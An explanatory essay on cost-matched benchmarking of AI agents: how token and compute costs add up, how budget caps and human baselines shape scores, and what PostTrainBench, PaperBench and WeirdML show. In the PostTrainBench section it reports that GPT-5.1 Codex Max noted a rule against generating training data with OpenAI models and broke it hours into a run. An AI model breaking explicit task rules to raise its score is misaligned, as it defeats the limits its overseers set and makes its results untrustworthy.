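# Cost-matched benchmarking: testing AI agents with the budget that a human's work would cost

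## What an agent spends when it takes a test

Cost-matched benchmarking tests AI agents by letting them spend up to what a person's labour on the same task would cost. The name is descriptive, not an established term. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and developers and governments use the scores to judge what AI systems can do. An agent's score depends partly on how much money it is allowed to spend.

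An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can write code, execute it, read the result and try again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the agent under test as the model and the harness together. A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from first prompt to final score. The budget is the most an agent may spend on a run, in tokens, dollars or time.

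### One run and its bill

In an invented example, an agent must write a program that sorts small pictures into ten classes, and its score is the share of unseen pictures that the program sorts correctly. The harness sends the model a first prompt containing the task, general instructions and a description of the tools. The model replies with a plan and a command to list the data files. The harness runs the command, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The model writes a training program, which crashes. The harness adds the error message to the conversation, and the model writes a correction. After forty calls, the model submits its program and the test scores it.

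Providers charge for the model's part of this by the token, the unit of text that a model reads or writes. The harness sends the whole conversation again at every call, so the model reads the first prompt once and then re-reads it 39 times. *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (Smith, 2026) compares this growing input to a snowball. To keep the cost down, providers store the results of processing text that the model has already read and charge less when that text is sent again. OpenAI charges separate rates for fresh input, cached (re-read) input and output.

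Suppose the first prompt is 10,000 tokens long and each call adds 3,000 more, 500 from the model and 2,500 from the tools. The token prices below are OpenAI's list prices for GPT-6 Sol, the second most expensive of its three GPT-6 models. The processor price is invented.

| Part of the bill | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input, including storage for re-reading | 127,000 tokens | $2.50 per million | $0.32 |
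| Cached input | 2,613,000 tokens | $0.20 per million | $0.52 |
| Output | 20,000 tokens | $10.00 per million | $0.20 |
| Experiment compute | 30 minutes on a graphics processor | $2.00 per hour | $1.00 |
| Total | | | $2.04 |

Output costs fifty times as much per token as cached input, yet the cached input is the larger item because there is so much of it. With a first prompt of *P* tokens and *a* tokens added per call, a run of *n* calls re-reads

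$$(n-1)P + \frac{a(n-1)(n-2)}{2}$$

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so a long run costs more per call than a short one. In the example the first twenty calls cost 41 cents in tokens and the last twenty cost 63.

Re-reading text is also a large part of real bills. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults from public code projects. For the one model whose spending they broke down, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest cost at every stage of the work. In a single run traced call by call, the charge for re-reading rose steadily, and spending jumped when the agent opened a new file, ran tests or wrote a script. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) examined about 2,800 billed runs of Anthropic's coding agent,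 Claude Code, and found that storing and re-reading text made up roughly 80% of the bill. In a separate, partly inferred breakdown, they attributed about 75% of the cost to the harness's standing instructions and tool descriptions, so two agents that use the same model in different harnesses can have quite different bills.

Experiment compute is the processor time that the agent's programs use, excluding the compute that runs the model. OpenAI, for instance, bills by the minute for the containers in which an agent's code runs. On a machine-learning task, experiment compute can cost about as much as the tokens, as it does in the example. METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, argues that a proper measure of spending should include it.

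The same tokens can also cost very different amounts. On GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most expensive GPT-6 model, every token rate is five times as high as in the run above, so the token bill would be $5.20 instead of $1.04. Anthropic charges between 2.5% and 10% of the ordinary input price for cached input, depending on the model.

### Why tests have caps

No one knows what a run will cost until it ends. Bai and colleagues report that one run can use up to thirty times as many tokens as another on the same task, though that is an extreme. When one model attempted one problem four times, the most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports an even smaller spread of 1.34 times between reruns of an identical task description. Agents also predict their own token use poorly. When Bai and colleagues asked them to estimate it in advance,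 the best correlation with actual use was 0.39, and every model underestimated.

A cap at least sets the most a test can cost. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts the cost of running one agent through SWE-bench Verified once at several hundred dollars, and a team developing an agent may want dozens of runs. Caps also save time, because agents often don't recognise when they can't solve a task. In tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens on the problems that every model failed than on those that every model solved.

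A shared limit also makes agents' scores easier to compare. If one agent may spend ten times as much as another, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of which is better. *A²E* (2026), which compares nine harnesses, therefore gives them all the same step limit and timeout. METR describes reporting the score at one fixed level of spending as typical. It also notes that a cap can keep a test hard. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that without its limit of 2.5 million tokens, agents succeeded so often that it could no longer calculate the measure it wanted.

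Caps take several forms. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, collected the limits that developers and benchmark authors had published, among them these:

| What the cap counts | Example |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 million per run on FrontierMath (advanced mathematics), as run by the research group Epoch AI |
| Turns (calls to the model) | 50 to 250 on SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) |
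| Submissions | 1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) |
| Clock time | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours on Terminal-Bench 2.0, depending on the task |
| Dollars | $2 in the original SWE-Bench Pro paper |

Published sources often don't state the limit. Of 61 that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no dollar cap. Readers can't tell whether those tests had no such limit or had one that the source didn't report.

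A limit set in one unit can be converted only roughly into another. McFadyen and colleagues estimated from their own runs that 50 turns on SWE-Bench Pro correspond to about 473,000 tokens and 250 turns to about 16 million. Five times the turns used about 34 times the tokens, probably in large part because the agent re-reads a growing amount of text. Some studies combine limits. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) stops a run at ten hours or 5 million weighted tokens, where an output token counts as two fresh input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of one. The weighted count tracks cost in dollars more closely, but still only approximately, since OpenAI charges five times as much for GPT-6 output as for fresh input. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, avoids the problem by setting its main limit in dollars.

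A run may exceed even a clearly stated budget cap. In *GateTruth* (2026), which tests agents on chip-design tasks, the harness checks the budget only between steps, so one long model call or tool call can put a run over its limit.

### Budget allowed and budget used

An agent may stop well before it has used its whole budget. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on a powerful graphics processor to improve a language model by further training. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs*, a blog post by METR researchers, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Codex models stop after two to four hours on average. Raising the limit to twenty hours would not change a run that ends after three hours.

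Low spending is also ambiguous, because the agent may have been efficient or may have barely tried. In *GateTruth*, the best performer among three Anthropic models also cost the least. Another model, Llama 4 Maverick, spent almost nothing and met none of its eight objectives, which suggests that it gave up early.

Comparing an agent's cheap runs with its expensive ones does not show what a larger budget would do. Bai and colleagues ranked four runs of the same agent on the same problem by cost, and found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. But they did not vary the budget, and the expensive runs contained far more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Getting stuck makes an agent spend more. To measure the effect of a larger budget, a tester has to change the budget or follow the score as spending rises within a run.

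### What people would need for the same task

A human baseline is the measured or estimated time, cost and score of people doing the same task as the agent. Some authors measure it by having people do the task. For PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, OpenAI had researchers with machine-learning PhDs attempt the task. Their best of three attempts scored about twice as high as the best agent, with four times the time budget, according to joelbkr.

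Other baselines are guesses rather than timed attempts. SWE-bench Verified sorts its problems by how long experts think a professional developer would need: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or longer. For WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, the author estimates a few hours per task. Guesses cost far less to get than timed attempts, but they are a weaker basis for a budget. At a wage of $100 an hour, the band from 15 minutes to an hour covers $25 to $100. A guess also comes without a measured score, so nobody knows how well a person would have done in that time.

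The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues found only a modest association between the time bands experts assigned to tasks and the tokens agents used (a rank correlation of 0.32). About one in nine of the tasks rated at over an hour took fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

### The spending curve

A single score at a single budget is one point on a longer line. A spending curve gives the score as a function of money spent, and one can draw it for a person as well as for an agent. Here are two invented curves for the picture-sorting task, with a human who earns $100 an hour and with experiment compute left out:

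| Money spent | Agent's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 60% | 10% (after three minutes) |
| $50 | 70% | 40% (after half an hour) |
| $500 | 72% | 90% (after five hours) |

At $5 the agent is far ahead, because the human has barely read the instructions and can only guess at random among ten classes. At $500 the human leads by 18 points. The agent and the human are the same in both cases, and only the budget at which the test stops is different. The agent's score has also plateaued by $500, rising only two points over the last $450 of spending.

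Drawing a real curve takes some decisions. McFadyen and colleagues, who measure spending in tokens, record for each run *i* its final credited score, *s*, and the number of tokens, *κ*, at which the run first reached that score. The height of the curve at *t* tokens is then the average over all *N* runs:

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i\,\mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le t)$$

The factor **1** equals one if the run had reached its score by then and zero otherwise. Each run keeps credit for its best answer, so the curve never falls. This scoring favors the agent, which may submit a right answer and later replace it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most of their benchmarks.

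The measured curves differ in shape. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath added nearly 12 percentage points on average, with wide variation between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. So a tester who uses only one budget cannot tell from the score alone whether the agent was near its plateau or still improving with more tokens.

The problem is worst when the agent and the human stop at different levels of spending. Suppose a tester stops the agent at $5, where it scores 60%, and compares that with the human's 90% at $500. The 30-point gap then reflects both a difference in ability and a hundredfold difference in spending. In the invented table, the agent's score at $500 shows that most of the gap would remain. If another agent's score kept rising with spending, the gap might close or reverse. A test that stopped at $5 would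 not show what either agent would score with the human's budget.

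## What it means to match the cost of human labour

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, Becker (2026) argues that benchmark scores often understate what agents can do, because agents never get to use "adequate labor". His evidence comes from earlier benchmark results, including some of METR's own on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Joel Becker works at METR but published the post on his own blog. It uses "we" throughout, so he seems to have had at least one co-author. The post was out by 5 May 2026, when the link site Backlist listed it.

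### Two places to stop

A footnote defines adequate labour as letting the agent spend tokens until its performance plateaus or, "if you care about cost", until it has spent more than a human would on the same task.

These rules can give very different budgets. In the invented picture-sorting example, the agent scored 70% at $50 and 72% at $500, while the human reached 90% at $500. A tester who considers the agent's two-point gain a plateau would stop the agent at about $50, while the human-cost rule would allow it $500. The choice hardly matters here because it changes the agent's score by only two points.

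Suppose a human scores 90% at a cost of $500, while an agent scores 50% at $50, 80% at $500 and 95% at $5,000. Under the human-cost rule, the agent stops at $500, ten points behind the human. Under the plateau rule, it continues to at least $5,000, where it is five points ahead.

The plateau rule sometimes gives no budget, because the score at the plateau is undefined if the curve never flattens, as Cunningham (2026) points out in *Metrics of Agent Ability*. He cites AlphaCode, a program-writing system that solved almost nothing at the first try, over 15% of problems with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. A plateau may also reflect the limits of a single run rather than those of the agent. Becker notes that one long attempt usually levels off, but that a harness that makes many short attempts and keeps the best may go on improving. A tester who uses the plateau rule therefore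 has to specify how flat the curve must be and which harness to use. The human-cost rule avoids both questions, but it needs a price for the human's work.

### The matched budget

Cunningham, whose survey METR published in July 2026, writes $s_A(x)$ for the agent's score after spending $x$ and $s_H(x)$ for the human's. In that notation, the cost-matched budget for a target score $s$ is

$$B(s) = \min\{x : s_H(x) \ge s\}$$

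The budget $B(s)$ is the least money a human needs to reach the target score $s$. The agent may spend up to $B(s)$, and it passes if its score at that budget, $s_A(B(s))$, is at least $s$.

The definition gives no budget until someone names the target. Suppose the human in the picture-sorting example passes 70% after two hours, at a cost of $200:

| Target score | Matched budget | Agent's score with that budget | Result |
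|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50 | 70% | Pass |
| 70% | $200 | between 70% and 72% | Pass |
| 90% | $500 | 72% | Fail |

Whether an agent passes or fails depends on the target it has to reach. On a task with a simple pass mark, such as fixing a software fault, the pass mark is the target. On a task with a graded score, the tester has to choose a target score, and an estimate of human hours alone doesn't specify one. If no human has ever reached the target, there is no human cost on which to base a matched budget.

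Each side's spending should include the compute used for experiments, as well as the human's wages or the agent's tokens. Cunningham adds that a worker who expects to have a week plans differently from one who expects to have a day, so both the human and the agent should know their budget and the scoring rule in advance. A tester who gives an agent $5,000 and records its score after it has spent $500 has therefore not, strictly, run a matched test at $500.

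Cunningham's survey covers ten metrics, five that use only the agent's curve and five that also use a human's. Six of them look like this in the example, if the agent first reaches 70% at $50:

| Metric | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Score at a fixed expenditure | 60% at $5 |
| Score at the plateau | about 72% |
| Expenditure at a fixed score | $50 for 70% |
| What a human would need to spend to equal the agent's score | $200, for an agent that has spent $50 |
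| Human cost divided by agent cost at a fixed score | 4, at 70% |
| Pass or fail against a human's score | Fail at 90%, with $500 each |

The other four are the returns to extra spending, a score with the cost subtracted, the largest saving from using an agent instead of a human, and the expenditure horizon, which is the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget.

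Cost-matching is a version of the comparison in the last row of the table. METR's time horizon also builds on pass-or-fail comparisons of this kind. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. Cunningham notes that the agent's spending in these comparisons need not equal the human's, but calls equal spending a natural choice because it makes the result easier to interpret.

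### Four other ways to compare

A tester could instead give everyone the same time, the same number of tokens or the same dollar cap, or could skip budgets and compare prices. These come apart even in a small example. Let the target be 90%, which costs the human five hours and $500, and take two new agents:

- The small agent needs ten minutes, 2 million tokens and $4 for an attempt, and 5% of its attempts reach the target.
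- The large agent needs half an hour, 4 million tokens and $40 for an attempt, and 40% of its attempts reach the target.

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts one after another and can tell from its score when it has succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$.

| Rule | Small agent spends up to | Chance of success | Large agent spends up to | Chance of success |
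|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hours each | $120 | 79% | $400 | 99% |
| 20 million tokens each | $40 | 40% | $200 | 92% |
| $40 each | $40 | 40% | $40 | 40% |
| Cost-matched, $500 each | $500 | over 99% | $480 | over 99% |

The large agent looks much better under equal time or token limits, but it also costs three to five times as much to run. A token limit also can't be applied to the human, who doesn't use tokens.

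The agents tie when each has $40 to spend. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Agents That Matter* that every comparison of agents should control for cost. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, they found that calling a model several times could beat elaborate agents at much lower cost. They plot accuracy against dollars, and a single dollar cap is a cruder way to control for cost. It makes the agents comparable with each other, but the $40 isn't based on what a human would cost. A matched budget also gives every agent the same cap, but on each task the cap is what the human's work would cost. A tester who saw only the $40 row would conclude that neither agent is reliable, while the matched row shows that either would almost certainly do the job for the price of the human's work.

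Cost-of-pass sets no budget. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it as the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}}$$

The small agent succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, so it needs twenty attempts on average, and its cost-of-pass is $4 / 0.05 = $80. The large agent's is $40 / 0.4 = $100. The human's is $500, because Erol and colleagues assume a qualified expert is almost always right. By this measure the small agent is the best choice, despite its low success rate.

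### PostTrainBench: no human did the same task

Becker gives WeirdML, PostTrainBench and PaperBench as examples of benchmarks where agents may spend too little. A WeirdML run costs at most a few dollars. Neither PostTrainBench nor PaperBench gives a clean matched comparison.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, which is a language model without the further training that turns it into a useful assistant. The agent has ten hours to train the model for one test, such as school arithmetic or medical dialogue. In a weighted average over all 28 pairings of four base models and seven tests, the original base models scored 7.5%, the versions trained by the best agent (Claude Opus 4.6) scored 23.2%, and the developers' own finished versions scored 51.1%.

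Becker is right that the agents spent much less than it cost to make those finished versions, which are the only human comparison. Rank and colleagues estimate that training such versions takes thousands of processor hours. At their price of $2.50 to $3 an hour, a thousand hours costs at least $2,500, excluding salaries. The agent's ten processor hours cost up to about $30. Its tokens cost $600 to $750, apparently for all 28 pairings, or $21 to $27 per pairing.

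But a matched budget can't be computed from this, because the developers' result is one point on a human spending curve and the labour cost of reaching it is unknown. The developers also wanted a model that is good at many things, while the agent had a single test to aim at. Agents sometimes do better on that narrower job. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's base models to 89% on a test of calling software functions, where Google's own version scores 67%. Rank and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. A proper human baseline would give engineers the same base model, test and processor, and record their scores as the hours passed.

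It is also unclear how much a larger budget would help. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5's score levelled off after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max's was still improving at ten. They tried twenty-hour runs but abandoned them because the agents often stopped well before ten hours. Telling a model to reason harder had mixed effects. GPT-5.3 Codex used 2.8 times as many tokens and its score rose from 13.8% to 17.8%, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max used almost twice as many and its score fell from 19.7% to 17.2%.

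Long runs also give agents more time to cheat. In one such run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that the rules forbade generating training data with OpenAI's models, then did it anyway around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training.

Newer models score much higher without extra time. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 32.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 with the same ten hours and single processor. That is almost ten points above the best agent in the original paper, but 18 points below the developers' versions.

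### PaperBench: a smaller gap than the post suggests

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because people and agents did the same task. Agents had to replicate 20 papers without using the original authors' code, and a language model graded each attempt against a detailed checklist. Eight people who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted four of the papers, with three attempts at each.

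Becker's four-to-one ratio in time holds for the main experiment, in which the agents had 12 hours and the humans had 48. His two-to-one ratio in scores seems to compare results on different sets of papers. The best human attempts averaged 41.4% on three papers, and the best agent in the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0% on all 20. On the same three papers as the humans, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, so the humans' score was about 1.6 times as high.

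To compare o1 with humans over time, Starace and colleagues also let it run for 36 hours instead of 12. The model led at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the humans were ahead after 24 hours. More time would probably not have helped o1 much. Becker accepts that models from early 2025 plateaued within hours, but expects those from April 2026 to make better use of a large budget.

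In dollars the gap was wider than in hours. A 12-hour run of o1 cost about $400 in model use per paper. At $100 an hour, 48 hours of human work would cost $4,800, or twelve times as much. That makes $4,800 a first guess at the matched budget for a target of 41.4%, but three details of the study make it uncertain:

- **The hours include waiting.** If a participant's computer ran experiments overnight, those hours counted as work, so 48 hours of wages is too much.
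- **The score is the best of three attempts.** All three people worked for the first week, and only the best one continued. Anyone who wanted that score and didn't know in advance who would do best would have had to pay for the other two as well.
- **The humans could use AI.** The rules allowed assistants such as ChatGPT, so the human curve includes some work by language models.

In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), an agent system called AiScientist scored 61% on one of PaperBench's 20 papers. This score isn't comparable to the humans' 41.4%, which is an average over three papers, but it does suggest that o1's plateau doesn't predict how newer agents perform.

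### The argument and what it needs

Becker's argument has three premises, though he doesn't set them out as such:

1. On many benchmarks, agents spend much less than a human's work on the same task would cost.
2. The agents would score higher if they spent more.
3. The human's cost is a fair amount to let them spend.

The title's claim that scores would be higher depends only on the first two. The third is needed to decide how much higher a budget to test.

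To support the first premise, a benchmark has to report what its agents spent and what a person would cost at a stated score. PaperBench roughly does this. PostTrainBench shows a large gap in spending, but the amounts are not for the same task. Three examples are also too few to show how common such gaps are, and published sources often leave out the agent's budget.

Supporting the second premise requires spending curves that extend to the human's cost. A curve that is still rising at $400 is a poor guide to the score at $4,800. Becker cites a remark in the PostTrainBench paper that longer runs tend to score higher, but this is weak evidence, since a run may be long because it is going well. Rank and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they changed the time limit, and one model plateaued while the other didn't. The broadest evidence comes from McFadyen and colleagues,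 who compared the usual published token limits on seven benchmarks with the points at which models' scores levelled off. They conclude that tests with low budgets may miss abilities that only appear at higher ones, and that this problem may get worse as models improve. The premise is therefore plausible for many tasks, but a tester has to check it for each agent and benchmark.

No measurement can settle the third premise, because what counts as a fair budget depends on what the test is for. One objection is that a buyer wants the cheapest way to get the work done. In the example above, a buyer would pick the small agent at an expected $80 and have no reason to care what it could do with $500. Erol and colleagues take this view and send each problem to whichever is cheaper, a model or a human expert. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest, this cost $2.03 a problem when the choice was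 between OpenAI's o3-mini and the expert, and $14.01 when GPT-4o replaced o3-mini. They also found that common ways of spending more on a model, such as taking a majority vote over several answers, rarely saved more than they cost.

The argument against matching a human's cost is that a test of what a model can do has a different purpose. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish between evaluations for researchers, who want to know what makes models better, and evaluations for people choosing a product, who need to know the dollar cost. Other evaluations are for safety. Starace and colleagues suggest using PaperBench to measure autonomy for the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A safety team needs to know whether an agent can replicate new research for $4,000, even if it fails with $400.

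I think this reply works against the buyer's objection, but it doesn't get all the way to the third premise.

The plateau rule is better for testing whether an agent can do a job at all, since there is then no reason to stop at what a human costs. The human's cost is the right limit for the narrower question of whether the agent can do the job for no more than a person would charge. That question matters for forecasts of when agents will replace human labour, including in AI research. Becker has such uses in mind when he says we should compare the full costs of agents and humans.

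Buyers also have a reason to want tests with larger budgets, because an agent's cost-of-pass depends on the spending limit for each attempt. If a benchmark stops every attempt at $4 and none succeeds, the agent's cost-of-pass is infinite. The buyer then hires a human for $500, although a $300 attempt by the agent might have succeeded.

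## WeirdML, where agents spend a few dollars on hours of human work

Becker's third example is WeirdML, a benchmark of machine-learning problems on unfamiliar data. Its creator, Håvard Tveit Ihle, works for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, according to the notes for *Saturated*, an episode of The Glitchatorio podcast about the benchmark. He started it as a small side project. METR now provides funding to run the models, and Epoch AI includes the results in its public collection of benchmarks.

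Ihle has tested two models on both the regular benchmark and an agentic variant. In the regular benchmark, a model can do nothing but submit up to five programs. In the variant, it can also explore the data and run experiments before it submits anything. The variant costs two to five times as much, but still far less than a person's work, so it only partly tests Becker's claim.

### What makes a task weird

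Ihle looks for tasks that need little data but that a model can't solve by applying a standard recipe. In Shapes (Easy), each example is a list of 512 points in a square. Some points trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns from 1,000 labelled examples and then names the shape in new ones. Random guessing would score about 20%.

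The obvious program feeds all the coordinates into a neural network. But the points come in no meaningful order, so two lists that look different can show the same star. With so few examples, the network easily memorises the training data instead of learning the shapes. A better program first represents the points so that their order doesn't matter, for instance by dividing the square into a grid and counting the points in each cell. In the easy version, every shape has a fixed position, size and orientation, so the network only needs to learn which cells a star fills. The best models now get almost everything right.

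In Shapes (Hard), the position, size and orientation of each shape vary at random. A small tilted star in one corner fills none of the cells that a large upright star in the middle would fill, so the program has to use the positions of the points relative to one another. It also helps to make new training examples by moving, turning and resizing the old ones, because these changes don't affect which shape it is. In Ihle's first round of results, the best runs scored a little over 60%. The best score on his current WeirdML page is almost 90%, though most models still do little better than chance.

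Image Patch Shuffling (Hard) depends even more on a single idea. The program receives nine small patches of a colour photograph in random order and has to work out where each belongs. An easier version uses pictures of clothes on a black background, where a patch showing the left edge of a shirt belongs on the left. The hard version gives no such clue, so the program has to judge which patches fit together.

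In *Introducing the WeirdML Benchmark*, Ihle explains that the models missed a way to make many times more training puzzles. The training examples come with the correct positions, so a program can rebuild the original pictures, alter them in the usual ways, cut them up again and shuffle the pieces. Ihle had not seen any model do this, and none scored significantly above chance.

A person who spent an afternoon on either task would probably look at some examples, try something crude, see where it failed and try again. The regular benchmark gives a model few chances to work like that.

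### Five submissions, two minutes each

The model receives a description of the task and example code for loading the data and saving predictions, then writes a program. Ihle's pipeline runs the program for up to 120 seconds on one graphics processor with 12 GB of memory. The model then receives the program's printed output and its accuracy on the test data, and can submit a revised version. It gets five submissions, which allows four rounds of feedback.

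Only the best submission counts. If $a_{trj}$ is the accuracy of submission $j$ in run $r$ on task $t$, and the model makes $R_t$ runs on that task, its overall score is

$$\frac{1}{17}\sum_{t=1}^{17}\frac{1}{R_t}\sum_{r=1}^{R_t}\max_{1\le j\le 5} a_{trj}$$

Ihle usually makes five runs per task, because the same model can do very well on one run and badly on the next. For three expensive models (o3-pro, GPT-4.5 and Claude 4 Opus), he made only two.

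Ihle publicly describes six WeirdML tasks and gives only the names of thirteen newer ones, so that models can't have read about them online. The total of 19 matches Becker's post, but Ihle averages the scores over 17 tasks and doesn't explain the difference.

The first version of the benchmark had only the six public tasks. It allowed ten minutes per submission instead of two, and most models had at least fifteen runs per task. Its overall scores are therefore not comparable with the current ones.

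With only five replies, a model has few ways to spend money. It can think for longer before each reply, but it can't look at the data or test an idea without using up a submission. This may be why the cost of a run with a leading model has stayed about the same. OpenAI's o1-preview cost about $2 per run in the first version. In the current version, Claude Opus 4.7 costs $1.80 and GPT-5.5 costs $2.60, although both are far more capable. Compute for the five submissions adds at most 33 cents, for ten minutes of processor time at $2 an hour.

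Ihle's early results give some idea of what more submissions would do. Average accuracy rose with each of the five, by less each time, and he thought it would continue to rise after the fifth. He also checked whether the models were learning from the feedback or simply benefiting from extra tries. For three models he had more than fifty runs on every task, enough to compare two things:

- the best of five submissions in a normal run, where the model sees how each one did
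- the best of five first submissions from separate runs, where it sees nothing

The normal runs scored only slightly higher, so most of the benefit came from having more tries. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, the only reasoning model of the three, gained the most from feedback. Ihle expected smarter models to use feedback better, but he was careful not to conclude much from a single case.

### A few dollars against a few hundred

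Ihle estimates that each task would take a human a few hours. Becker values that labour at hundreds of dollars, while an agent's run costs at most a few dollars. He expects recent models to do much better, and possibly to saturate the benchmark, if they could spend as much as the human labour would cost.

Nobody has timed a person on these tasks. If the work takes three hours at $100 an hour, a person would cost $300, and GPT-5.5's $2.60 is less than 1% of that. One reader of Ihle's first post guessed that someone with a coding assistant would need only one hour, which would raise the share to 2.6%.

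The price of reaching a given score is also falling. Ihle tracked the cheapest model that reaches each level of accuracy up to 55% and estimates that the cost halves roughly every two months. If that continued for a year, a score that costs $2 today would cost about three cents. The human's $300 would stay the same, so a matched budget would buy more and more attempts at that level, though not necessarily a higher score.

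WeirdML also has no human score to use as the target for a matched budget. Ihle considered attempting a task himself but thought it would be unfair, because he had seen many of the models' solutions. He would know too much about the data in a new task of his own. He was also unsure whether the human should be allowed to use AI. Someone who could send the task to the best available model and improve on its answer would never score below that model.

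The imagined human also has better working conditions than a model in the regular benchmark. Ihle set these conditions out in a later post, *WeirdML time horizons*. The agentic variant comes closer to them:

| | Regular benchmark | Agentic variant | Imagined human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the training data | Only through submitted programs | Free | Free |
| Experiments before submitting | None | Yes, within a budget of 20 million tokens | Yes, for as long as needed |
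| Scored submissions | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Time limit per submission | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 120 seconds |

The human may also search the internet, which the agents can't do, and label training data by hand. One public task supplies 26 labelled digits and almost 16,000 unlabelled ones, so a patient person could make a lot of progress by labelling more of them.

A model's regular score and a human's score would differ because of both money and working conditions. A tester who gave the model $300 but still allowed only five blind submissions would not learn much, because the model would have little to spend the money on.

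### The same models as agents

For the agentic variant of WeirdML, Ihle ran two models in coding harnesses, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent worked in a sealed environment with the training data and a graphics processor. It could use up to 20 million tokens per task to explore the data and to train and test programs, and could then submit up to five programs. The 17 tasks, the hidden answers and the scoring method were the same as in the regular benchmark, so the scores are directly comparable.

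Each model went through all 17 tasks twice. On one pass the agent submitted its program as text, and on the other it gave the location of a file that it had already written. The two passes cost $305 for Opus 4.7 and $179 for GPT-5.5. Spread over 34 runs each, that gives the costs in this table:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular benchmark, score | 76.4% | 84.9% |
| Regular benchmark, cost per run | $1.80 | $2.60 |
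| Agentic, program sent as text | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Agentic, program sent as a file | 90.5% | 89.1% |
| Agentic, average score | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Agentic, cost per run | $9.00 | $5.30 |
| Gain, in percentage points | 11.5 | 3.3 |

Both models scored higher as agents. If the human's work costs $300, Opus 4.7 spent 3% of that and GPT-5.5 less than 2%. So Becker's claim that regular scores understate what the models can do holds for both on this benchmark, though much more so for Opus 4.7.

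Two passes are too few to measure the gains precisely. Opus 4.7's two passes differ by 5.2 points, almost half of its gain, and Ihle can't say whether sending a file really works better than sending text. But each model's lower pass still beats its regular score, by 8.9 points for Opus 4.7 and 2.5 for GPT-5.5. The regular scores also come from each model's best setting, which makes them a demanding baseline.

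The variant also changes how the two models compare. GPT-5.5 leads by 8.5 points on the regular benchmark but by only 0.4 with agents, much less than the difference between two passes of the same model. The agentic scores suggest that the two are about equally good at this kind of work and that GPT-5.5 is cheaper, while the regular scores alone would suggest that GPT-5.5 is clearly better.

### Fewer bad runs

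The agents came close to the best scores that models had already reached on the regular benchmark much more often than regular runs did, but they mostly did not beat those scores. This can still raise an average. Suppose a hypothetical model's five regular runs on a task score 95%, 95%, 95%, 50% and 40%, for an average of 75%. If the same model scores 94% on both of its runs as an agent, its average rises by 19 points, even though neither run matches its best regular score.

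It makes sense that an agent would have fewer bad runs, because it can use its own processor to find mistakes before it submits anything. In the regular benchmark, a program that crashes or is based on a wrong idea about the data uses up one of the five submissions. In Ihle's first results, the task with the unlabelled digits had by far the highest rate of failed submissions, because the models struggled to write the whole program without a mistake. Those that got a program working could score very well.

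Spending more could also reduce the number of bad runs without changing the harness. Five regular runs of Opus 4.7 cost $9.00, the same as one of its agentic runs, and two regular runs of GPT-5.5 cost $5.20, within ten cents of one of its agentic runs. A tester could therefore make several regular runs for about the price of one agentic run and keep the best. In the invented example, the best of five would score 95%, slightly better than the agent.

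Ihle doesn't report this comparison, although he usually makes five regular runs per task and so may already have the data. It would slightly favour the regular benchmark, because the best of five runs is the best of 25 submissions, chosen using the test answers. If the best of five regular runs still scored well below the agent, the agent's freedom to experiment would explain much of its advantage. If the two scored about the same, the advantage would come from spending $9, largely regardless of how the model spent it.

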